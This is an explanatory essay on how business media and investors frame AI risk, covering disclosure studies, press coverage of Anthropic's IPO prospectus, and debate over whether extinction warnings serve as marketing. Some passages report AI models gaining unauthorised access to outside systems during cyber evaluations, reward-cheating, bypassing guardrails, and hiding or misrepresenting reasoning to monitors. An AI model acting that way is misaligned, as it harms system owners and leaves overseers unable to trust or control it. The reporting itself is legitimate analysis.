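# How the Financial Press and Investor Audiences Have Shaped Public Narratives About AI Risk

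## The financial press, its readers and the meanings of "AI risk"

The financial press, also called the business press, writes for investors, traders and managers. It includes market wires, business newspapers, business television, investor magazines and newsletters. Its reporters follow AI closely because the companies that build it raise and spend enormous sums, and because investors want to know which other companies it will help or ruin. The general press covers many of the same events for the public at large. The two overlap, since general newspapers have business sections and The Wall Street Journal also covers politics, science and lifestyle.

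"AI risk" has no settled meaning in this coverage. A safety researcher may use the phrase to mean that a system could escape human control, while a fund manager may mean that a shareholding could lose value. Many readers outside finance encounter this ambiguity, since The Wall Street Journal's website and apps alone draw about 35 million users a month, far more than the number of people who trade for a living.

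### Who reads and who pays

The Bloomberg terminal, used by professionals, is a subscription system that puts prices, news, data and a chat network on a trader's desk. It costs about $30,000 a year per seat and in some years has brought in up to 90% of Bloomberg's revenue, according to *AI Can Mimic Bloomberg. Replacing the Terminal Is Another Matter* (Adoni, 2026). The traders Adoni interviewed look at it before anything else in the morning, some of them on the commute. One, who leads a quantitative research team at the broker Exness, starts with a command that lists the stories moving markets. A report of a biased hospital algorithm would seldom make such a list unless some company's shares moved with it.

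Dow Jones Newswires publishes more than 17,000 items a day, according to the annual report of its owner, News Corp (*Form 10-K*, 2026). Bloomberg and other data companies carry the items on their terminals to hundreds of thousands of professionals, and brokers' websites carry them to millions of individual investors. Automated trading programs also process the feed, so a headline can move a price before anyone has read it.

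Business dailies have a wider readership. The Journal had 4.83 million subscriptions in the spring of 2026, all but about 360,000 of them digital-only. The total includes subscriptions that companies and schools buy for their staff and students. Bloomberg Television, which belongs to the same company as the terminal, is available in more than 310 million homes. On business channels like it, chief executives and fund managers often discuss companies they run or invest in. Magazines such as Barron's and Fortune have room for company profiles and argument. Barron's is aimed at people who pick investments, and Fortune more at people who run businesses.

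Other news feeds serve retail investors, meaning individuals who trade with their own money. MarketWatch, which earns its revenue from advertising and a premium subscription, aims at active investors and has about 12 million users a month. Stock-screening sites such as Finviz run news articles beside their charts. Newsletters by professional investors serve a similar market. Their subscribers pay for the judgement of one person, who may own the shares under discussion.

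Readers and their employers provide only part of the financial press's revenue. Advertisers pay to reach what News Corp calls "an attractive consumer demographic", and sponsors pay for conferences. AI companies now pay too. When it announced its annual results, News Corp (2026) named OpenAI and Meta as firms with which it has content deals. Financial information is also more profitable than general news. News Corp's Dow Jones division, which publishes the Journal, Barron's and the newswire, earned $663 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in the year to June 2026. News Corp's general newspapers and broadcasters earned $139 million on nearly the same revenue. Part of that gap comes from the compliance databases and energy price data that Dow Jones also sells.

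### Investor risk and societal risk

Investor risk is the chance that a holder of shares or debt loses money. Societal risk is the chance of harm to people at large, whether or not any investor loses money. The two often rise together, but a delay for safety reasons can raise investor risk while lowering societal risk.

Suppose an AI developer's testers find that its new model would help criminals break into hospital networks, and they put the chance of a serious attack at 5% if the company launches now. Such an attack would do $100 billion of harm, and the company's lawyers expect courts to make it pay $5 billion of that. A three-month delay would remove the danger, but the company would lose $2 billion in profit as customers signed with a rival.

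The delay costs shareholders $2 billion and spares them an expected liability of $0.25 billion (5% of $5 billion), leaving them $1.75 billion worse off. It spares everyone else an expected loss of $4.75 billion (5% of the remaining $95 billion). The delay therefore benefits the public at the owners' expense, and a reporter who writes for the owners can accurately describe it as a setback. The results differ because the company would be liable for only $5 billion of the $100 billion in harm. If the courts would make it pay more than $40 billion, shareholders would also want to wait.

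The same gap appears in company documents. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) examines the prospectus of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A prospectus is the document that a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). The modern form grew out of the railway manias, as a way to tell investors what could go wrong for them. In Anthropic's prospectus, job losses and catastrophes appear as possible costs to the company. Chakravorti contrasts this with the harm AI has already done to people who hold no shares, such as someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, or a Kenyan moderator with the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. He is promoting a second public document, based on a register of AI harms that he built with Oxfam, but his distinction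 between risks to investors and harm to others doesn't depend on that proposal.

Investors notice when a company must balance their returns against a stated public purpose, as Anthropic must because it is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would discount the stock for that reason. In *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), published before the prospectus, analysts at the market-research firm PitchBook scored Anthropic's "governance optionality" at 8.0 and estimated that the filing might move the score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. They listed as an open question the status of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission. They wanted to know how the trust affected the price, whereas a member of the public might ask whether it could stop a dangerous launch.

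### What "AI risk" can mean in a business story

Business reporters use the phrase for at least seven different things, and the person who stands to lose changes from one to the next.

- Overvaluation. Share prices may assume profits that never arrive. Anthropic's valuation went from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion by June, roughly twenty times its annualised revenue of $47 billion, by the figures in SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. The losers here are whoever bought late. An AI that works safely but earns too little is a disaster in this sense and in no other.

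- Disruption of an incumbent. AI may let a newcomer do cheaply what an established company does expensively. In a February article on Finviz, Cingari (2026) told this kind of story about Bloomberg: he wrote in the headline that the AI company Perplexity had made the terminal into a subscription at $200 a month. The brokers whom Adoni interviewed in June had no plans to give up their terminals. Had the headline been right, Bloomberg's owners would have lost and its customers would have gained.

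- Litigation. People whom AI has harmed, or whose work it has used, may sue. Anthropic warns investors that even its own public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation", a line that Chakravorti picks out. Candour about societal risk thereby becomes an investor risk.

- Regulation and politics. A government may restrict a product or stop buying it. The US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning that the fight could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. In stories of this type the rule itself is the danger, even where officials wrote it to protect the public.

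- Cyberattack. Criminals already use AI to find weaknesses in software and to write malicious code. The victim's customers and the victim's shareholders both lose, so investor and societal risk lie closer together here than almost anywhere else on the list.

- Job loss. For workers this is a threat to their living. For the investor it can be good news, since a smaller payroll means a higher profit, and it turns into a risk when it provokes strikes, new laws or weaker spending.

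- Catastrophe. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan also quotes its warning that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover the worst incident. Markets have trouble with this meaning. No portfolio protects its owner against human extinction.

The meanings of "AI risk" are easy to confuse. A headline about "AI fears" on a day when share prices fall is usually about overvaluation or disruption, but a reader who has just heard a scientist warn of catastrophe could reasonably think it refers to that.

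### Frames, agendas and hype

Researchers who study news call such a choice about what to stress a frame. A frame suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what somebody should do. The invented delay could have two accurate headlines. "Shares slide as launch slips" makes lost revenue the problem and caution the cause, which suggests that the developer should hurry. "Developer holds back model that could help hackers" makes the attack the problem and safeguards the remedy.

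Editors faced the same sort of choice in October 2026 with Anthropic's prospectus, filed on a form called the S-1. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) has a subheading about "existential risk to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, stressed how unusual the document was for Wall Street, with a chart comparing its 69,800 words on risk with Quantinuum's 50,400 and Meta's 15,600. This framing made the filing look startlingly frank. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety and was not reading as a prospective buyer, came to nearly the opposite view of the same text. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he judged that the company was playing down the danger "quite a lot", along with its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

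Agenda-setting is a different effect, in which news outlets lead their audience to think an issue is important by covering it often and prominently, whatever opinion the audience then forms. The terminal command that ranks stories by market movement sets an agenda for traders every morning. Neither effect is automatic. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, stress that audiences rarely simply adopt a frame, and that education, personal values and experience of the subject change what a reader takes from a story. Companies and governments also influence the news through public relations.

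Researchers measure frames with content analysis, the systematic coding of a defined set of articles so that outlets or periods can be compared. Vicsek and colleagues, for example, searched a database for articles in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, and kept the 208 that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. Three trained graduate students scored the articles on 40 variables, including the benefits and costs mentioned, the sources quoted and the use of extravagant language. The researchers then had the students code some of the same articles and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The scores generally exceeded 0.80. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. These figures don't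 measure what readers came to believe, and the sample ends a few months before ChatGPT's release.

The tone of coverage also matters for the technology itself. Sociologists who study expectations argue that promises about a technology's future affect how it develops. A confident forecast draws investors, their money pays for researchers and computers, and the results make the next forecast easier to believe. Disappointment can have the opposite effect, as funding dries up and work slows. AI now depends heavily on this mechanism. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing. Commitments on that scale make sense only if investors and customers continue to expect a great deal from models that do not yet exist.

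Hype is the extreme case, which Vicsek and colleagues define as extravagant language about the technology combined with rising media attention. By that definition, AI was not in a hype phase in the three newspapers in 2021–22, when talk of disappointment was more common than grand promises and most articles contained neither. Some scholars use a broader definition that also counts dystopian fear, including lurid warnings about AI. Vicsek and colleagues' definition is easier to apply to an article, but it leaves out warnings.

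### From a minor topic to the prospectus

The same three newspapers published very little about AI between 2010 and 2015. By Vicsek and colleagues' count, coverage climbed from 2016, peaked in 2019 and then slipped, before surging in 2023 after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. By 2026, AI news was moving the share prices of companies that do not make AI models. A large fund of software companies' shares had lost about 24% between New Year and early March, which *Perplexity AI's Computer AI clones Bloomberg's $30,000 terminal* (Griffin, 2026) attributes to worry that AI would undercut their business. Financial reporters were already assessing Anthropic's public offering in June, and the prospectus, published on 26 October, devoted about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risk.

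## What AI companies tell investors about danger

US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, enforces this requirement under Item 105 of Regulation S-K. Companies list these risks under the heading "Risk Factors", first in the prospectus and then every year in their annual report, Form 10-K. The SEC has adopted no rules specific to AI, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), so companies apply the same materiality test to AI risks. Under that test, they must disclose a potential harm to bystanders only if it could also hurt the company through a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers.

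### Why lawyers list too much

A false or incomplete filing can lead to SEC enforcement, shareholder lawsuits and occasionally criminal charges against executives. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) reports that SEC enforcement across all subjects totaled 583 actions and $8.2 billion in financial remedies in the 2024 fiscal year.

If a company's filing doesn't mention that its chatbot might give dangerous advice, and the chatbot does so, shareholders who lost money can argue that the company hid the danger. An unneeded warning only makes the filing a paragraph longer. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls this kind of drafting "inherently defensive". Companies have much less reason to be specific, because a detailed account of a weakness is also evidence that they knew about it. These incentives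 would tend to produce long, vague lists of risks.

The same thing happened earlier with cybersecurity warnings. Researchers once found that companies that warned of cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, so the warnings were informative. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include the warnings regardless of their exposure, and the link weakened (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). When every company gives a warning, investors can't use it to tell which companies are in danger.

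The law also limits how companies, including those preparing to list, may write about AI. A company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical after it has already happened, or by exaggerating what a product does. The SEC has fined companies for such exaggeration, which it calls "AI-washing".

### What companies write in their annual reports

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 US companies for words such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The Conference Board, a business research organisation, has counted AI risks in the filings of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Its latest figures come from its press release *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (PR Newswire, 2026). For Britain, Jaworski and Sutton's *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a language model to classify passages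 in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies.

| Companies | Share mentioning AI as a risk, early | Share mentioning AI as a risk, late | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US companies filing a 10-K | 4% (2020) | 43% (2024) | Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues |
| S&P 500 | 12% (2023) | 83% (2025) | PR Newswire |
| UK-listed companies | 2.8% (2020) | 41.2% (2025) | Jaworski and Sutton |

The years don't match exactly, since the British study uses the publication date and the study of all US companies uses the year reported on. The Conference Board (2025) first put the later S&P figure at 72%, based on filings available by mid-August 2025. All three series show the same steep rise after ChatGPT.

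Much of the increase comes from companies that don't treat AI as part of their business. In the 2024 filings, 26% of US companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in their business descriptions. Only 7% mentioned it in their business descriptions but not among their risks.

Researchers agree less about which risks companies name most. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues hand-coded 444 sentences from 50 companies and found about 11 sentences per filing on legal risks, eight on competitive risks, five on wider dangers such as fraud and biased systems, and two on reputation. Fortune (2025) reported Conference Board figures that rank reputation first, with 38% of S&P 500 companies mentioning it. Counting sentences and counting companies can produce different rankings because a company may need only one sentence to say that a faulty chatbot could harm its reputation.

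Counts vary even for a single risk. Fortune reports that one in five S&P 500 companies warn of AI-related cyber threats, while Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* reports two in five, based on a count by the Autonomy Institute, a think tank. These shares are rough, and a reporter who quotes one to the percentage point overstates how precisely it is known.

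None of the 50 companies in the hand-coded sample mentioned worker displacement, AI's environmental damage or dangerous capabilities. The largest technology companies tended to attribute wider harms to other people's misuse of their products. Meta's vague warning that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products" was typical. Companies rarely mention human-level AI. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) found only 29 companies that had used the term "artificial general intelligence" or similar language since 2023.

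Jaworski and Sutton tried to measure how vague companies' statements about AI risk are. They defined a passage as boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in any report, such as a remark that AI is evolving quickly and may affect the business. A substantive passage had to describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated date. In 2025, 643 of 1,561 British reports (41%) mentioned AI as a risk, and 67 (4.3%) were rated substantive. Most of the others that mentioned it only named an area of risk. A language model did the rating and one person checked a sample, so the line between the categories is imprecise, but moving it a little would not close the gap of 37 percentage points.

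Companies might be vague because their lawyers fear liability, because boards don't yet know how to manage AI, or because annual reports are always vague. Jaworski and Sutton can't tell from the text alone which of these explanations are right. But they show that companies almost never report harm AI has already caused. The model flagged past harm in seven of the 9,821 reports, and when the researchers read those passages, they found an actual AI-caused incident in four.

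### Which harms companies leave out

Allmendinger and colleagues approached the same problem by starting from 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm. They kept the 1,901 that involved a company with SEC filings both before and after the event. Language models, whose choices closely matched a human coder's, sorted the incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk. The researchers could then check whether a company had warned of that type of harm before it happened, and whether it did so in its next filing.

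In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's owner, had already warned of that type of incident in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet had not warned of that type of incident beforehand and added no warning afterwards.

For half of the incidents in the full set, companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk. They disclosed it for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms (disinformation, damage to the supply of news and the concentration of power). Chance doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers randomly shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents, 29% of the social harms came out as disclosed in advance, compared with 1% in the real data.

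When a biased system turns someone away, that person can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, which gives the company a cost to report, but the public has no such claim when its news gets worse. The researchers saw only the companies' filings, not their costs, so they can't rule out that some companies left out costs they bore, though they think these harms probably cost the companies little. Company size also matters. Apple had a relevant warning in place for 12 of its 72 incidents and Amazon for 8 of its 150, perhaps because one incident seems trivial to investors in such large companies.

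Disclosure has improved in most areas. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. That share has barely changed for social harms, where 67 of 70 incidents since the start of 2024 had no matching warning. Companies also still rarely make specific admissions, and revised a warning to refer to the product or harm involved in only 23 of 1,901 cases.

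The study excludes private companies because they file nothing with the SEC, though OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic's prospectus was therefore a new kind of document, in which a leading AI laboratory had to describe its dangers under the same legal duty as Apple or Meta.

### What Anthropic wrote

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its Form S-1 on 1 June 2026, almost five months before it published the prospectus. In between, business journalists wondered how its lawyers would describe the risk of extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called causing the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried to draft one.

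Anthropic's risk section takes up about 30% of a 240,000-word filing, by Chakravorti's figures, and is more than four times as long as Meta's was. But length is a poor measure of danger. Quantinuum, which ranks second in the Axios chart, makes quantum computers, which are not generally feared as a threat to humanity. Much of Anthropic's section also covers ordinary business risks. The company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, and it acknowledges that it has underestimated its computing needs in the past.

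ABC News quoted nearly all of Anthropic's sentence about extinction. Anthropic wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry, that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people do not build and run them with proper safeguards. The company reports this as a concern that some people hold and gives no probability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been blunter elsewhere and puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes.

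The company is more direct about nearer dangers. It writes that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people seeking chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It tells investors that Claude writes a large and growing share of its code and increasingly does its safety research, and that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could undermine that work. Some models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well they behave.

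It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Mills reports. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected further credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This amount of detail is unusual, since listed companies rarely mention their own AI incidents.

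### How four outlets presented it

Fortune, Axios, ABC and CBS all led with the extraordinary risks, and three of them overstated the sentence about extinction. ABC wrote in its subheading that Anthropic "says its products could pose" such a risk. Mills, at Axios, wrote of "the chance its own technology could put humanity at risk", and Nolan, at Fortune, of a danger from "the technology the company sells". All three turned a concern about advanced AI in general into a company's warning about its own product. The inference is fair, since Anthropic is trying to build such systems, and ABC and Fortune both gave the more careful wording further down. But someone who read only the headlines would think Anthropic had made an admission about its own products that its lawyers had avoided.

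The outlets differed more in what they put next to the extinction warning. Nolan picked five threats to Anthropic's business, and her headline listed the end of humanity with the company's feud with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. That presents extinction as another investment risk. Mills called the list "the wildest IPO risk factors in history" and stressed a possible conflict for shareholders to watch between pressure to build better models and the company's safety commitments.

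ABC illustrated its story with a harm to people who own no shares, using a photograph and caption about Philadelphia police officials who said an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. It also quoted Anthropic's hopes for scientific progress and cures for major diseases. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* ran on MoneyWatch, the network's personal finance site, with the question "What could possibly go wrong?" in the headline and a joke about "a dangerous game" at the start. It was also the one story that brought in the history of IPOs early. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. This makes the length of Anthropic's list much less surprising, but doesn't explain the sentence about extinction.

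### Whose losses the prospectus leaves out

Chakravorti objects that the prospectus treats harm only as a possible cost to Anthropic, and he supports this by comparing it with his register of 103 AI risks. One case he cites is a Polish doctor whose skills eroded from relying too heavily on an algorithm. He writes that Anthropic mentions overreliance once in passing and never mentions the loss of human skill.

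Chakravorti also wants a "Public Risk Statement" from Anthropic, which would cover matters such as who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects, but he complains that its reports so far describe effort rather than results.

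Allmendinger and colleagues support Chakravorti's general point, because they found that companies leave out harms to the public. Anthropic did better than its peers in one respect. Nolan quotes its warning that AI could "concentrate power and wealth" in ways that harm society, whereas listed companies had no matching disclosure for 38 of 40 incidents of that type. A lawyer could fairly answer that a prospectus exists to inform buyers of shares, and that this one did. Chakravorti's complaint is really about what the law requires. European sustainability rules already use a broader test, double materiality, under which a company must report both what could hurt its finances and how its activities affect other people.

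### The argument that doom sells

Some critics think even the extinction warnings serve shareholders. The dispute intensified in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that the warning was publicity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

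Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, sets out the case most clearly. He is a professor of communication at Boston College. In outline, his argument runs:

1. AI developers need vast amounts of capital, and their business model is still speculative.
2. Investors will provide that capital only for a technology of extraordinary power.
3. Nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation.
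4. So people who hear that AI could kill everyone also hear that it is worth a fortune.

Serazio jokes that anything able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle your work emails. He accepts that the danger may be real and the warnings sincere, but argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whatever the speaker intends.

Richard Seymour makes a related argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour also thinks the staff are sincere. He adds that the danger lets the companies justify their existence on the grounds that careless people will build the technology if careful people don't. He calls the extinction story a fantasy because a language model has no goals of its own, a claim that Serazio's argument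 does not need.

In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the Canadian technology critic Marx (2026) argues that stories of rogue agents attract press attention and impress potential investors, but that the environmental damage AI companies do is the greater threat. The news site Zeteo published the essay alongside one by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who argues for taking the threat of rogue AI seriously.

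The argument is weakest where it infers value from danger. A virus can be very powerful but worth nothing to a buyer, because the buyer can't direct it. An AI model is worth money only if it does what its owner wants, and the extinction warning is that it might not. Danger therefore raises the price only if investors believe the developer will stay in control, at least until they have sold their shares. A salesman would normally claim to have a plan for this, but Hubinger told the public that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

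### What the replies establish

The law required Anthropic to list its material risks, and its chief executive had publicly estimated the odds of disaster. If the company had left out extinction, any shareholder who later sued could have quoted him. This explains the sentence in the prospectus without assuming a marketing motive, but it doesn't explain why people mention extinction in interviews and posts on X, where no law requires it.

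The State of AI, a site that covers the industry, argued before the filing that talk of existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic, and that a document signed by its directors and officers would test it. In his close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, treats misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. I count this as evidence that the talk of existential risk isn't deliberate salesmanship, because if it attracted buyers, one might expect more of it in the document written to sell the shares. The evidence is modest, since securities lawyers tone down these documents anyway.

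People in the field were warning of extinction long before AI companies moved to sell shares to the public. Seymour himself notes that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, and the open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems appeared in March 2023, more than three years before Anthropic's draft filing. The warnings were therefore not invented for the IPO. The timing is weaker evidence against the broader charge that they help companies raise money, because AI laboratories were seeking private funding throughout those years, and Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, also warned of extinction.

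Employees who resign give up a salary and have less to gain from the company's sales, though they can still hold shares. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he is sincere. But Serazio and Seymour already concede sincerity, so the resignation counts mainly against Marx's title. Hubinger's case is more awkward because he stayed, and Seymour describes his statement as officially sanctioned.

**Embarrassing incidents.** A model that breaks into a real computer system may both frighten and impress people, as Marx would point out. But a false tip in a murder inquiry only makes the company look bad, and telling customers that people have got round its safeguards doesn't help sales. The break-ins also bear on Seymour's claim that the danger is a fantasy. The models caused trouble while pursuing tasks that people had given them, so the harm did not depend on their having goals of their own.

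### What would settle it

The sales-pitch argument predicts that warnings make investors keener, so the most direct test is how investors respond. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) put the question to several investors and analysts two days after Coxon's thread. When Peck asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, he said "No." The subject did not necessarily come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh, who runs technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, came closer to Serazio's view. He reasoned that if models are that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, which makes optional spending compulsory. The attention was what a company wants during an IPO roadshow, the meetings where it courts investors.

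Singh's explanation of how danger can create value is stronger than the one based on sheer power, because it holds even if nobody trusts the developer to stay in control. An arms dealer profits from fear in the same way. Sarma's answer fits the argument less well, since investors who ignore the warnings are not paying extra because of them. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that opinions were "all over the map" and that some feared the talk would backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's.

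A handful of interviews can't show how the market responds to extinction warnings. A proper test would give similar investors two versions of the same prospectus, one without the warning, and ask what they would pay. I don't know of anyone who has run this test. Researchers could also check whether companies' warnings cluster around fundraising, or whether executives talk about catastrophe more to investors than to regulators. If a lawsuit ever made internal emails public, they might show whether anyone discussed the warnings as publicity.

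Giving up revenue to reduce the danger would also be evidence that a company's warnings are more than advertising. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company, but won't slow development unless the whole industry does. A cynic would predict that refusal, but a company that sincerely feared the danger might also refuse if it believed a less careful rival would take its place. The refusal therefore doesn't settle whether the company's warnings are sincere.

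I think deliberate salesmanship is the least plausible version, given how quietly Anthropic handled the subject in its sales document, and that Serazio's weaker claim about effects remains open. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, gave Peck a reason to doubt that the effects are large. He worries far less about AI ending humanity than about an operational failure like the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of the market value of the security company CrowdStrike, a kind of loss that investors can estimate and sell to avoid.

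## How reporting for investors turns AI harm into a question about prices

Malek worries most about losses he can estimate, and reporters who write for investors have to find such losses in the day's events. Suppose criminals use an AI system to shut down the computers of a publicly traded hospital chain, and surgeons have to postpone patients' operations. A reporter on a market wire looks for companies whose revenue, costs or legal position will change. The hospital chain loses income, its insurer faces a claim, and its software supplier may face a lawsuit. The reporter then calls analysts, who estimate the losses and name companies that could gain, such as sellers of security software. The finished story may open with the rise in security companies' share prices and mention the patients in only one sentence.

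When a government office uses its own algorithm to detect benefit fraud and wrongly accuses thousands of families, they may suffer more than the patients did. But no listed company loses a sale or faces a suit, so the analysts have nothing to estimate. The Dutch case that Chakravorti cites is an example. The general press may pursue such a case for months, while the market wire leaves it out without anyone having judged the families unimportant.

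A harm therefore becomes a market story only if it can affect a share price. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) lists the main ways this can happen as regulation, litigation, reputation, demand for products, production costs and investment opportunities. Investors' moral objections can also affect prices. Shen cites research on alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, whose shares some institutions avoid on principle and which have earned higher returns for other investors. If enough funds refused to own an AI company, its share price could fall even though it had broken no law and lost no customers. A market reporter could then cover the harm, though the story would probably focus on the funds.

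### A warning from inside the laboratories

Early on 24 November 2026, Axios published Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills that many staff no longer thought it was safe to release the strongest models. In internal tests, those models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain.

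Mills gave two technical reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to get the reward, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, or give the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought this was fixable. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

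Mills had already moved towards a story about prices. Axios filed the report under Business, and the first reason she gave for its importance was that the problem could slow the AI boom.

About three hours later Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, posted a one-sentence summary on X. The investor site 24/7 Wall St. wrote a short item around that post, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026), and listed the post as its only source. The item ran among market updates on Peloton's $300 million share buyback and Nike's Jordan brand. It said the core risk for investors was that "models held back for safety reasons are models that do not generate revenue". It named data-centre builders, chip suppliers and cloud platforms as the losers, saying investors had priced their shares on the assumption that AI companies would keep releasing better models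 on schedule.

24/7 Wall St. left out the cheating, the hidden reasoning and the calls to stop training. It also left out some facts that an investor would have wanted. It advised readers to watch whether either company responded publicly and whether any product announcements slipped, but Mills had already printed replies from both companies. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The site passed on one useful point, that a warning from employees is harder to dismiss than one from outsiders.

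Its reasoning about revenue was also weaker than it looked. Some insiders want the companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell products that use them, in fields such as science and mathematics. A company that did this would still earn money and need chips. Shareholders' main worry would ease, but the employees' would remain, since a model that nobody can control is dangerous to run inside a company too. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

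24/7 Wall St. quoted no analyst and named no winners. A longer market story might well have included Singh's argument that dangerous models force everyone to buy AI for defence, which would have given it some winners to name.

Writers for other audiences kept different parts of the report. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) presented it to celebrity-news readers as a worry about what the laboratories were "cooking up". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, subtitled his newsletter post *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026) "And it's not about stock prices". He called on the companies to withdraw AI agents with internet access until adequate safety measures were in place, and on the government to step in if they refused. He acknowledged that some of the alarm might be public relations.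 He also cited the chief executives' financial interests, but as a reason not to trust them with the decision.

This is one story, and 24/7 Wall St.'s item was very short, so the example can't show how often investor outlets leave out the danger itself. Later sections cover studies that compare outlets systematically.

### What investors did with a real delay

If 24/7 Wall St. was right about investors, news of safety problems and delays should have pushed AI shares down. They did fall on 24 November, and Anthropic dropped below the $83 price at which it had gone public five days earlier. But Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026) attributed the day's losses to expected tariffs and concerns about data-centre spending and inflation, and did not mention the Axios report. Nvidia's fall also reversed part of a 31% gain from the day before, when its board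 reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (Choe, 2026) similarly described a surge that had fizzled.

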